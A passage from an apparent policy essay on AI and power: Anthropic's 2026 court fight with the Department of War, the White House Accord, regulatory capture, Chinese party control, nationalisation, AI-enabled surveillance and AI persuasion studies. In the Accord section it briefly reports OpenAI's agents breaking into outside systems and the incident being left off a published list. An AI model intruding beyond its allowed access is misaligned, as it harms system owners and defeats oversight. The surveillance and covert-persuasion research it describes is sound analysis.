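Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

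Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This went far beyond choosing another supplier, since it would have stopped a company that made army boots from using Claude for its accounts. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department.

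The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and told him they were "very close". The government's lawyers later argued that the continued talks showed the dispute was not about Anthropic's speech. In California, Judge Rita Lin drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that the government would not have tried to close a deal with a company it believed to be a saboteur.

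### What the courts decided

The Department had designated Anthropic under two laws, each challenged in a different court, and Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic in August. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. In September it ruled for the government by two votes to one.

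| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses a "supply chain risk" | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
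| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Lawful because the Department had to act quickly |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | The exclusion stands |

The courts also focused on different risks. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. The government did not rebut this in California, where it also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The D.C. Circuit's majority was more concerned with future versions, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new one and the Department cannot keep using an old model forever.

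The majority identified a real form of dependence, but its argument applies to every developer, since OpenAI and Google also shape their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" in the 2018 law meant deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

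Claude therefore remains excluded from the Department's systems under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott and most of the government-wide ban, although Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

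### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, so a company whose terms determine what an army may do is making public policy without a public mandate. Michael's account of the December meeting is the best evidence for this objection, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The objection would also apply to a company with much worse values, such as one that refused to let the army defend a country where the company had no customers.

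But a supplier's refusal amounts to a veto only if the buyer can't get what it wants elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns, and Amodei offered to help it switch to one. Anthropic's terms would have amounted to military policy only if Claude had been irreplaceable or every other leading developer had insisted on the same terms.

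The ban offers some evidence of how replaceable Claude was. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within about a week. The Department of War gave itself 180 days to stop using it. Trade associations told the court that contractors did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. Even after the ban, the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it.

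The other reading of the dispute is that a government should not be able to punish a company for turning it down. Both courts accepted that the Department could stop buying from Anthropic, and Lin's ruling expressly left it free to do so. It is hard to say when a decision not to buy becomes a punishment, but Hegseth's boycott seems clearly to have crossed that line because it reached private business unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about being associated with it.

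Lawfare, a publication on national security law, accepted that Claude raised some questions about the supplier's reliability but found serious legal problems in the government's response. Both points seem right. The Department had good reason to want a supplier without special conditions, and it could have had one by ending the contract.

The Department could turn to OpenAI, so competition protected it from depending on Anthropic. Competition did much less to protect anyone who shared Anthropic's worries about surveillance, because a government with five possible suppliers needs only one to agree. To restrain a government, several suppliers would have to refuse, or a legislature would have to prohibit the use. Police forces also buy AI systems, and armies are automating weapons, so the same problem will arise well beyond this contract.

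### The White House Accord

Relations between the government and the industry were much friendlier on 29 September 2026, when leading technology executives, including Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump at a White House lunch. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the Accord's main commitments, which encourage companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent their AI from breaking into other people's systems, and hire an outside auditor. The last two respond to a real problem, as OpenAI's agents had recently broken into several outside systems, including the portal of Australia's public health service.

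The auditor reports to an "independent committee", which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty under the Accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not say what they would be. Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues, and suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry.

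Publicly traded American companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors. But they have to publish their audited accounts, and since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, a separate oversight board has inspected the auditors and can fine them. Under the Accord, a company's board can keep an alarming report private, and its shareholders may prefer that it does.

The Accord could still do some good. Outside auditors may find faults that a company's staff missed, and voluntary commitments can start much sooner than a law. Prosecutors and private plaintiffs can also use existing laws against companies whose AI causes harm. But the arrangement suits both parties, because the companies avoid binding rules and the administration can claim to have acted without slowing an industry it wants to grow.

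OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, which would define how companies report incidents. Görgen points out that OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August, told the Australian government on 10 September, and then left the intrusion off a list of incidents it published with its own reporting rules. An outside regulator could have asked OpenAI to explain the omission.

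### How companies influence the law

Companies can also influence binding law. The day before the lunch, according to Görgen, Amodei gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. A company that helps shape such a bill can influence what officials would have to prove before acting against that company.

A law that let the government block a model only after proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk would favour developers. A court might not call the danger imminent if a model might help someone build a biological weapon in two years, and much of the evidence would be on the company's own computers. But the requirement would also protect developers from officials who wanted to block a model for political reasons, and Anthropic had just spent months fighting a government that had banned its products without a hearing.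 Because the same clause can benefit both the public and the company that drafted it, regulatory influence is hard to judge from a bill's text alone.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. With AI, regulators also face an acute shortage of expertise. Officials who want to know what a frontier model can do mostly have to ask the company that built it, and the company's answer shapes which risks they regulate.

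Offering a senator suggestions is legal, common and well short of capture. AI companies also disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more regulation. Capture would be easier if the leading companies wanted the same things, and they seem closest to agreement on setting their own standards.

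Some of these companies now have a place in diplomacy as well. *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes a lunch at the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, where the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat on either side of Trump. Being at the lunch gave the executives no authority, but it let them make their case to several governments at once, a chance that no trade union or consumer group had there.

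### How China ties companies to the party

In China the Communist Party has several ways to influence private companies without owning them. Companies must allow party members to set up party organisations inside them. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. State investors also hold small stakes, often called "golden shares", that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats.

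Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that formal ownership reveals little about a large Chinese company, because private and state-owned firms both depend on official favour for access to markets and subsidies, and both carry out government policy. This dependence can also help the companies grow. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023) that Chinese facial recognition firms produced more commercial software after winning contracts that gave them access to large amounts of government data.

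The clearest contrast with Anthropic is Ant Group, a financial technology company founded by Jack Ma. In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later they halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. Ant then reorganised its business as they wanted. Anthropic sued the US government, won in one court and lost in another, and kept criticising officials. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so a Chinese AI company that refused the army's terms would have little hope of a similar ruling.

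The Chinese state still needs its companies. After the crackdown that began with Ant, private investment weakened, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping held a public meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and the founder of DeepSeek. This need gives successful companies some room to bargain, but only as long as the party thinks it needs them. The US is a long way from this system, but its government's stake in Intel and the payments from Nvidia resemble China's methods more than the usual American approach of regulating companies and buying from them at arm's length.

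### Would nationalisation help?

If private control of powerful AI is the problem, a government could take over the companies that build it. In a democracy, the government's control would rest on elections and public law. The government could also end a dangerous race between domestic developers, protect their models from spies and spend the profits on the public.

Nationalisation removes one centre of power but hands that power to the government, which already controls the police, the army and the tax system. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They tentatively concluded that merging Western AI development into a single project would be a mistake, largely because it would remove rival projects that could check one another.

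Merging AI companies with the state would remove the independence that let Anthropic, in its dispute, refuse a contract, publish its reasons and go to court. If a government laboratory had built Claude, its director could have objected to mass surveillance, but the Secretary could have appointed a new director. Any remaining restraint would have had to come from staff, legislators or the law.

A government can own an AI laboratory without giving the president control of it. Many countries own their central banks but prevent ministers from setting interest rates. A legislature could put a national AI laboratory under a similarly independent board, whose members serve staggered terms and can be removed only for misconduct. The board's independence would be hard to sustain for a technology with direct military uses, since few governments would let an independent board decide whether the army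 got better weapons.

Buying the companies would also be very expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion in September 2026, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Seizing a company's operations in an emergency might be cheaper, but the president would need legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without Congress's approval.

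A government has less reason to buy a company it can already direct. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have left shareholders with their property but taken away the company's ability to refuse the government's demands. This sort of partial nationalisation deserves more attention than a formal takeover because it is cheaper and can happen without an announcement.

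### What keeps companies and the state apart

A state is less dependent on an AI supplier if it can switch to another. Agencies can keep their data in formats that other systems can read, regularly test a second model, and retain staff who could do the work without AI. Those staff will be cut first when budgets are tight, because keeping them looks wasteful in an ordinary year. Having several suppliers reduces each one's power over the state, but it does not limit the state's own power in the same way. Most of the suppliers may also rely on the same few owners of compute.

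Publishing contract terms would help citizens and legislators see what both sides had agreed to. Much of what is known about Anthropic's terms became public only because the company sued. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement with the Department "safety theater," but outsiders could not judge whether he was right without the full contract. Some military details have to remain secret, but there is little reason to keep a ban on surveillance of citizens secret.

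Legislatures and courts also need their own access to capable AI and to people who understand it. In the California case, almost all the technical evidence came from Anthropic, and the government failed to answer it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two D.C. Circuit judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Department's distrust of the company might justify the exclusion. Technical advisers working for the court could have told the judges how much testing the Department can do before it installs a new model.

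Congress and the courts should not depend on the executive for access to AI. The 2025 agreement to supply them with Claude went through the General Services Administration, an executive agency, which suspended Anthropic's models on its own platform the day Trump ordered the ban. A president who could withdraw AI from the branches that oversee him would have a considerable advantage over them, especially if his own officials were using AI to draft rules and legal arguments faster than human staff could read them.

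### From procurement to political power

This mechanism mainly affects political power, through public administration and regulation. It also affects military power through defence procurement, where a contract can determine both what an army can do and who can stop it. The companies involved already have economic power, and they can turn some of it into influence over public decisions when a government depends on them. Officials can also use their control over contracts and licences to turn political power into economic power.

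Countries that buy their AI from abroad face both kinds of leverage. A foreign ministry that relies on an American model could lose access because the supplier objects to what the ministry is doing or because the US government orders the supplier to stop, and the ministry would have no vote in either decision.

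## Surveillance that suppresses opposition

Citizens whose labour nobody needs can still protest or revolt if they can organise. A government with good enough surveillance may be able to stop them before they organise. Its police collect records of what people do and say, link the records to particular people, pick out those who might cause trouble, and then punish or frighten them. AI reduces the labour needed for each of these steps, which matters most for reading and listening because they used to require many trusted staff.

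### How surveillance becomes repression

Collecting data was already cheap before the recent advances in AI. Phones, payment systems and social media produce records through ordinary use, and cameras cost little. *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen et al., 2025), cites press accounts that by 2021 Shanghai's Pudong district had connected at least 290,000 cameras to its "City Brain", a computer system for running the district. No police force could watch that many screens, so without AI most of the footage would be useful only after a crime, when officers knew where to look.

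Facial recognition can identify a stranger from a picture, and linked databases can then supply the person's address, employer and contacts. China did much of this linking before modern AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) describes a police system that sent an automatic alert when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing. Local officers then stopped the journey.

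Picking out dissent used to be the most laborious part of surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and nearly 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million, and still could not listen to most phone calls. If a similar force monitored a million people who each spent 20 minutes a day on the phone, it would have about 333,000 hours of calls to listen to each day. That is a full day's work for 42,000 listeners, who would cost about $2 million a day if each were paid $50. Software that transcribes speech for ten cents an hour would cost $33,000 a day. A language model priced at ten cents per million tokens could then read the transcripts, about four billion tokens, for another $400.

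Human listeners also have to be loyal. They can warn the people they listen to or tell the public about the surveillance, as Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, did in 2013. A force that needs 40 analysts instead of 42,000 listeners has far fewer people who might expose it, and can choose them more carefully.

Arresting and imprisoning people still takes staff. But a government can freeze a bank account or refuse a train ticket automatically, and a warning by phone takes one officer a few minutes. Often no punishment or warning is needed, because people who assume the state is watching change their behaviour on their own, as *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* points out.

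### Why stopping a few people can stop a movement

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Mark Granovetter, 1978) shows that two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently. In its model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are protesting. But if police detain the person with threshold 1 beforehand, only one person protests, because everyone else would join only if at least two others were protesting.

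Police who detained one of the 100 at random would do much worse, because the chain would break at a random point and, on average, about 50 people would still protest. Surveillance is valuable to police because they can use it to work out whom to detain.

Real movements are usually sturdier than this. If a crowd of 100 had two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, arresting any one person would not stop the other 99 from joining. But surveillance can also work without arrests, by making everyone more cautious. If fear raised every threshold in Granovetter's crowd by one, nobody would go first, so all 100 would stay at home.

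Large crowds used to give protesters some protection from being identified. If police can identify only 50 people, each protester's risk is 5% in a crowd of 1,000 and 0.5% in a crowd of 10,000. Cameras that can identify 80% of any crowd would remove this protection, because each person's risk would be 80% whatever the crowd's size. In 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose Covid lockdowns. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities later tracked down and warned even people who had covered their faces and never dealt with the police.

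But identifying people is easier than punishing them all. In 2025 Hungary banned the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify and fine anyone who attended. Well over 100,000 people came anyway, and the police announced they would not fine the attendees. Prosecutors later charged the city's mayor, who helped organise the march.

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran argued that such movements take everyone by surprise because people who dislike a regime hide this from one another, so each of them underestimates how many others would join a protest. The communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable in early 1989, but nearly all had fallen by the end of the year, as each protest showed more people that they were not alone. Surveillance makes citizens afraid to speak, which keeps them from learning how many others share their views. If it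 also lets the ruler read their private messages, he may know who his opponents are before they know about each other.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI can suppress protest. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, classing protests, public demands and threats as unrest. They searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police or other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

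Police bought more AI after unrest in their prefecture, a unit roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings. When unrest in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, AI purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on police budgets. They used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather measures, the conditions that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether those conditions led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

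An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with more cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect either, which makes it less likely that the result arose because places with more police AI were richer or better run. A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

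The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so some other difference between prefectures could still explain part of the result. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from no reduction to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end before police had language models that could read what people write.

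Repression also improved the technology. Two years after winning a security contract that followed local unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (49%) than it otherwise would have. Such companies were also more likely to start exporting.

### Repression in place of benefits

Xu argues that better surveillance changes how a dictator treats everyone, including people who never protest. A dictator can prevent revolt by repressing people or by giving them benefits in exchange for support. Arresting only the radicals would be cheap, but he cannot identify them because frightened people hide their opinions. He therefore spends money on benefits such as welfare and schools, which keep moderate critics from joining the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on benefits.

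Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. Its first phase ended in 2005. Counties in the roughly 40 prefectures that finished it on time then increased their security spending by 11.6% more than other counties. A second method, which adjusts for each county's earlier spending, gives a difference of 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Surveillance also led to more arrests of political activists and less spending on public goods.

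Xu infers which prefectures finished on time from a list of police bureaus that won awards for their work on the project, so those 40 may just have had more ambitious police. Security budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime. But the arrests support the same conclusion, and they come from separate data on a later phase of the project, which added street cameras.

If Xu is right, surveillance would make the loss of economic leverage considerably worse. A government that no longer needs healthy and educated workers might still pay for clinics and schools to keep the population quiet, but good surveillance would weaken that reason too.

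### Who buys surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had unrest.

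Uganda's government used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on dissent after protests, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

Democracies also buy surveillance AI. The average strong democracy in the data made about 18 purchases, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made fewer than nine, largely because democracies tend to be richer. The figures count only announced deals and don't measure how buyers used the technology. Most autocracies lack China's money and technology companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes cruder methods, such as Cameroon's shutdown of the internet in a rebellious region.

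### Language models in Chinese policing and censorship

Ryan and colleagues studied Chinese tenders, company documents, job advertisements and official announcements to learn how the state uses newer AI. These sources are better evidence of what officials want than of what they have, because police may never use a feature they order and sellers tend to exaggerate. The table therefore separates reported use from stated aims.

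| System | Reported use | Stated aim or capability |
|---|---|---|
| City Brain, Hangzhou | Matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, whom police arrested within 17 minutes (2020) | Processing the city's data with the language model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
| AI platform, Zhangjiang, Shanghai | None described | Raising an alarm when crowds gather |
| Police platform, Weiyuan County, Gansu | Only the police bureau's own announcement | Analysing suspects' movements to help deploy officers |
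| 206 System, Shanghai | Advises on arrest and bail, using more than 50 factors | Assessing how dangerous a suspect is to society |
| Opinion monitoring in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages | Some testing | Analysing text, audio and video to control communications |

The evidence is strongest for the 206 System, because two academics had inside access to it. They found that the factors it used included a suspect's job, assets and credit history, and that prosecutors did not tell the defence how the system reached its recommendations. Shanghai's prosecutors also have a newer tool based on language models. If it recommends prosecution, dropping the case takes more work than going ahead, because the prosecutor has to explain why and submit a form for approval.

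Censorship is a more established use of language models. Chinese law makes companies censor their own platforms, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI systems that find and delete banned material within seconds. They also sell these tools to smaller firms. Tencent's system also gives users risk scores based on their behaviour and can monitor workplace group chats.

People still do part of the work of censorship. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 advertisements from 2025 for censorship jobs and found that employers wanted political judgement, which AI lacked when dealing with satire, coded language or sudden changes in what the party allowed. Most of the jobs paid only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, about $420 to $840. Censors' corrections help train the AI, so companies may need fewer censors in future. Surveillance outside the internet also depends partly on people. *Xi Jinping's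 Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how the government combines digital surveillance with grassroots organisations.

Some Chinese officials have used ChatGPT, which occasionally lets outsiders see what they are working on. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts apparently linked to government bodies that asked for help with surveillance plans and with profiling critics. One user wanted promotional material for a tool that would search X, Facebook and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The case shows demand for such a tool but doesn't show that the tool worked. OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used it, and Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* notes that OpenAI's models did none of the monitoring.

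A case from February 2026 is much better evidence of actual repression. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) documents Chinese "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. Lyngaas reported for CNN that a law enforcement official used ChatGPT like a diary of the campaign. By the official's account, operators posed as US immigration officers to frighten a dissident in America, and used forged American court papers to try to get another dissident's social media account removed. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* reports that the campaign seemed to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, so it still needed a large staff. Later that year, OpenAI (2026) banned more accounts whose users had asked for risk assessments of protests and help designing monitoring systems.

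These reports cover only people who chose an American product that OpenAI does not offer in China. A police force that uses DeepSeek on its own computers would never appear in them. OpenAI also presents its own technology as "democratic AI", which gives it a commercial reason to publicise Chinese abuses.

### Linked records in democracies

Democratic governments also use AI to link and search records. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help it choose whom to deport and track who has left. The inventory of AI systems that the Department of Homeland Security published in January 2026 is a better source on actual use than the contract, which describes what ICE wanted. The inventory includes Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing their faces,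 and a tool that summarises tips from the public.

Much of the data in surveillance systems comes from people who supplied it for another purpose. In 2025 ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. In November a federal judge suspended the sharing after finding that it probably broke tax confidentiality law.

Besides enforcing immigration law, the US government has used its immigration powers against protesters. In 2025 it tried to deport foreign students and academics who had spoken out in support of Palestinians. An official testified in court that analysts had looked into more than 5,000 people, most of them named on an anonymous website, and had written reports on 100 to 200 of them. Professors told the court that they had stopped protesting or publishing on the subject. In September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that the policy violated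 the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The analysts could check only a few thousand names because people had to do the checking. A language model could write similar reports on millions of people for very little money. Anthropic was worried about this sort of use when it refused to drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans.

### The dictator's information problem

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could leave dictators worse informed. Officials already tell a dictator what he wants to hear, and people who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so his data include false praise and leave out criticism. An AI system trained on such data would repeat its errors, and he might trust the system more because it seemed objective.

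China's lockdown protests support this argument. The government had one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems and still let public anger build until people protested in several cities. It dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks.

But the same system helped police find the protesters afterwards. Movements and contacts are harder to fake than opinions, so a ruler can badly misjudge what the public thinks and still know who met whom. The information problem therefore does more to make dictators govern badly than to stop them from catching organisers. Bad government could still eventually bring them down by causing a crisis too large for the police to contain.

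Fear may also make a society less inventive. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) weighs this harm against the benefit of the extra data that surveillance gives China's AI developers, and leaves open which is greater.

### Errors, evasion and ordinary crime

Protest organisers are rare, so even an accurate surveillance system would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are organising protests, and a system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers and 9,990 other people, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

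A fair court could not convict anyone on that basis, but a secret police force that only wanted to warn each person might accept the errors. In Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs on a vast scale, early versions of a police system wrongly classified some people as high-risk. According to Ryan and colleagues, police had orders to follow the system without question. Mistakes like these can create new enemies for a government, but they can also convince people that nobody is safe.

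People can evade surveillance by wearing masks, writing in code or leaving their phones at home. These precautions help a small group of friends much more than a mass movement, which has to recruit strangers and tell them where to meet. If thousands of people can understand a coded message, the police probably can too.

Police have good reason to use many of the same tools against crime. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts. Alerts led to 962 arrests, many of them of people wanted for serious offences. But the system would work equally well with a list of union organisers, so protection against such misuse depends heavily on who writes the watchlist and who can inspect it.

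### Where the law holds and where it fails

The European Union has some of the strictest rules on police use of facial recognition. Since February 2025, its AI Act has barred police from using it live in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police normally need approval from a judge or independent authority. But the Act does not cover national security, and it has looser rules for searches of recorded footage, which police can use to identify protesters the day after a protest.

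The US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Government agencies have avoided this requirement by buying location data from commercial brokers. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not.

People also have trouble challenging surveillance they cannot prove. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case against a US surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications.

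A court can limit surveillance only if the government obeys its rulings. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a man who had staged a peaceful protest in the Moscow metro. Russia had left the court's jurisdiction the year before, and the ruling had no visible effect on its police.

Laws that stop agencies from collecting or combining data are probably more durable than laws about how they may use it. A new government can change the rules on use within weeks, but it cannot search records that nobody kept. The downside is that police also lose evidence that would have helped them solve crimes.

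### What happens to organised opposition

This surveillance works through policing and communications, and it does the most damage to civil society: the unions, churches, student groups and newspapers through which people discover that others share their views. Companies can also use it. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Amazon's grocery chain Whole Foods was scoring its stores by how likely their workers were to unionise. An employer that can anticipate a union gains economic power over its staff.

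A government that uses surveillance to suppress opposition gains political power without having to abolish elections. An opposition party can remain legal and still fail to find candidates, donors or volunteers if the police visit the first few people who offer to help.

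## Control over what people know and believe

A company or government that controls what people know has less need to monitor and punish its opponents, because few people resist something they have not noticed or have come to support. AI can provide this kind of control in four ways.

| Route | Who holds the lever | What a listener could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | Anyone with a capable model and access to an audience, plus the developer, who decides what the model will argue for | That an AI is arguing with them, but often not which of its claims are false |
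| Covert slant in AI assistants | The developer, and governments that regulate it or fill the web with their own text | Very little in a single answer, though an audit of many answers can find a pattern |
| Selection of what people see | Owners of social media feeds, search engines and assistants that choose sources | What appears, but not what is missing |
| Secrecy | AI developers and governments | Nothing, until an insider, a court or an inspector reveals it |

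### Open persuasion

In text conversations, AI is now more persuasive than highly skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

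The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

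Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did no better, moving opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than AI did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

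Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Anyone who wants lasting influence would probably have to keep talking to people, which is easiest for a company whose assistant those people use every day.

Rich campaigns will gain most if the best models are expensive or hard to get, because models differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on a total of 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements and that Claude models were the most persuasive. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a wealthy opponent. Even with equal access, developers would still have power because they could decide which positions their models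 refuse to argue for.

### Why hidden persuasion did so much worse

The people in these experiments had agreed to a long conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot can change people's political views when they are using it for something else. They built a chatbot, paid American voters to use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

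In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, users in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues treated a question about a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation. On a three-question scale, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one (0.034 standard deviations against 0.36).

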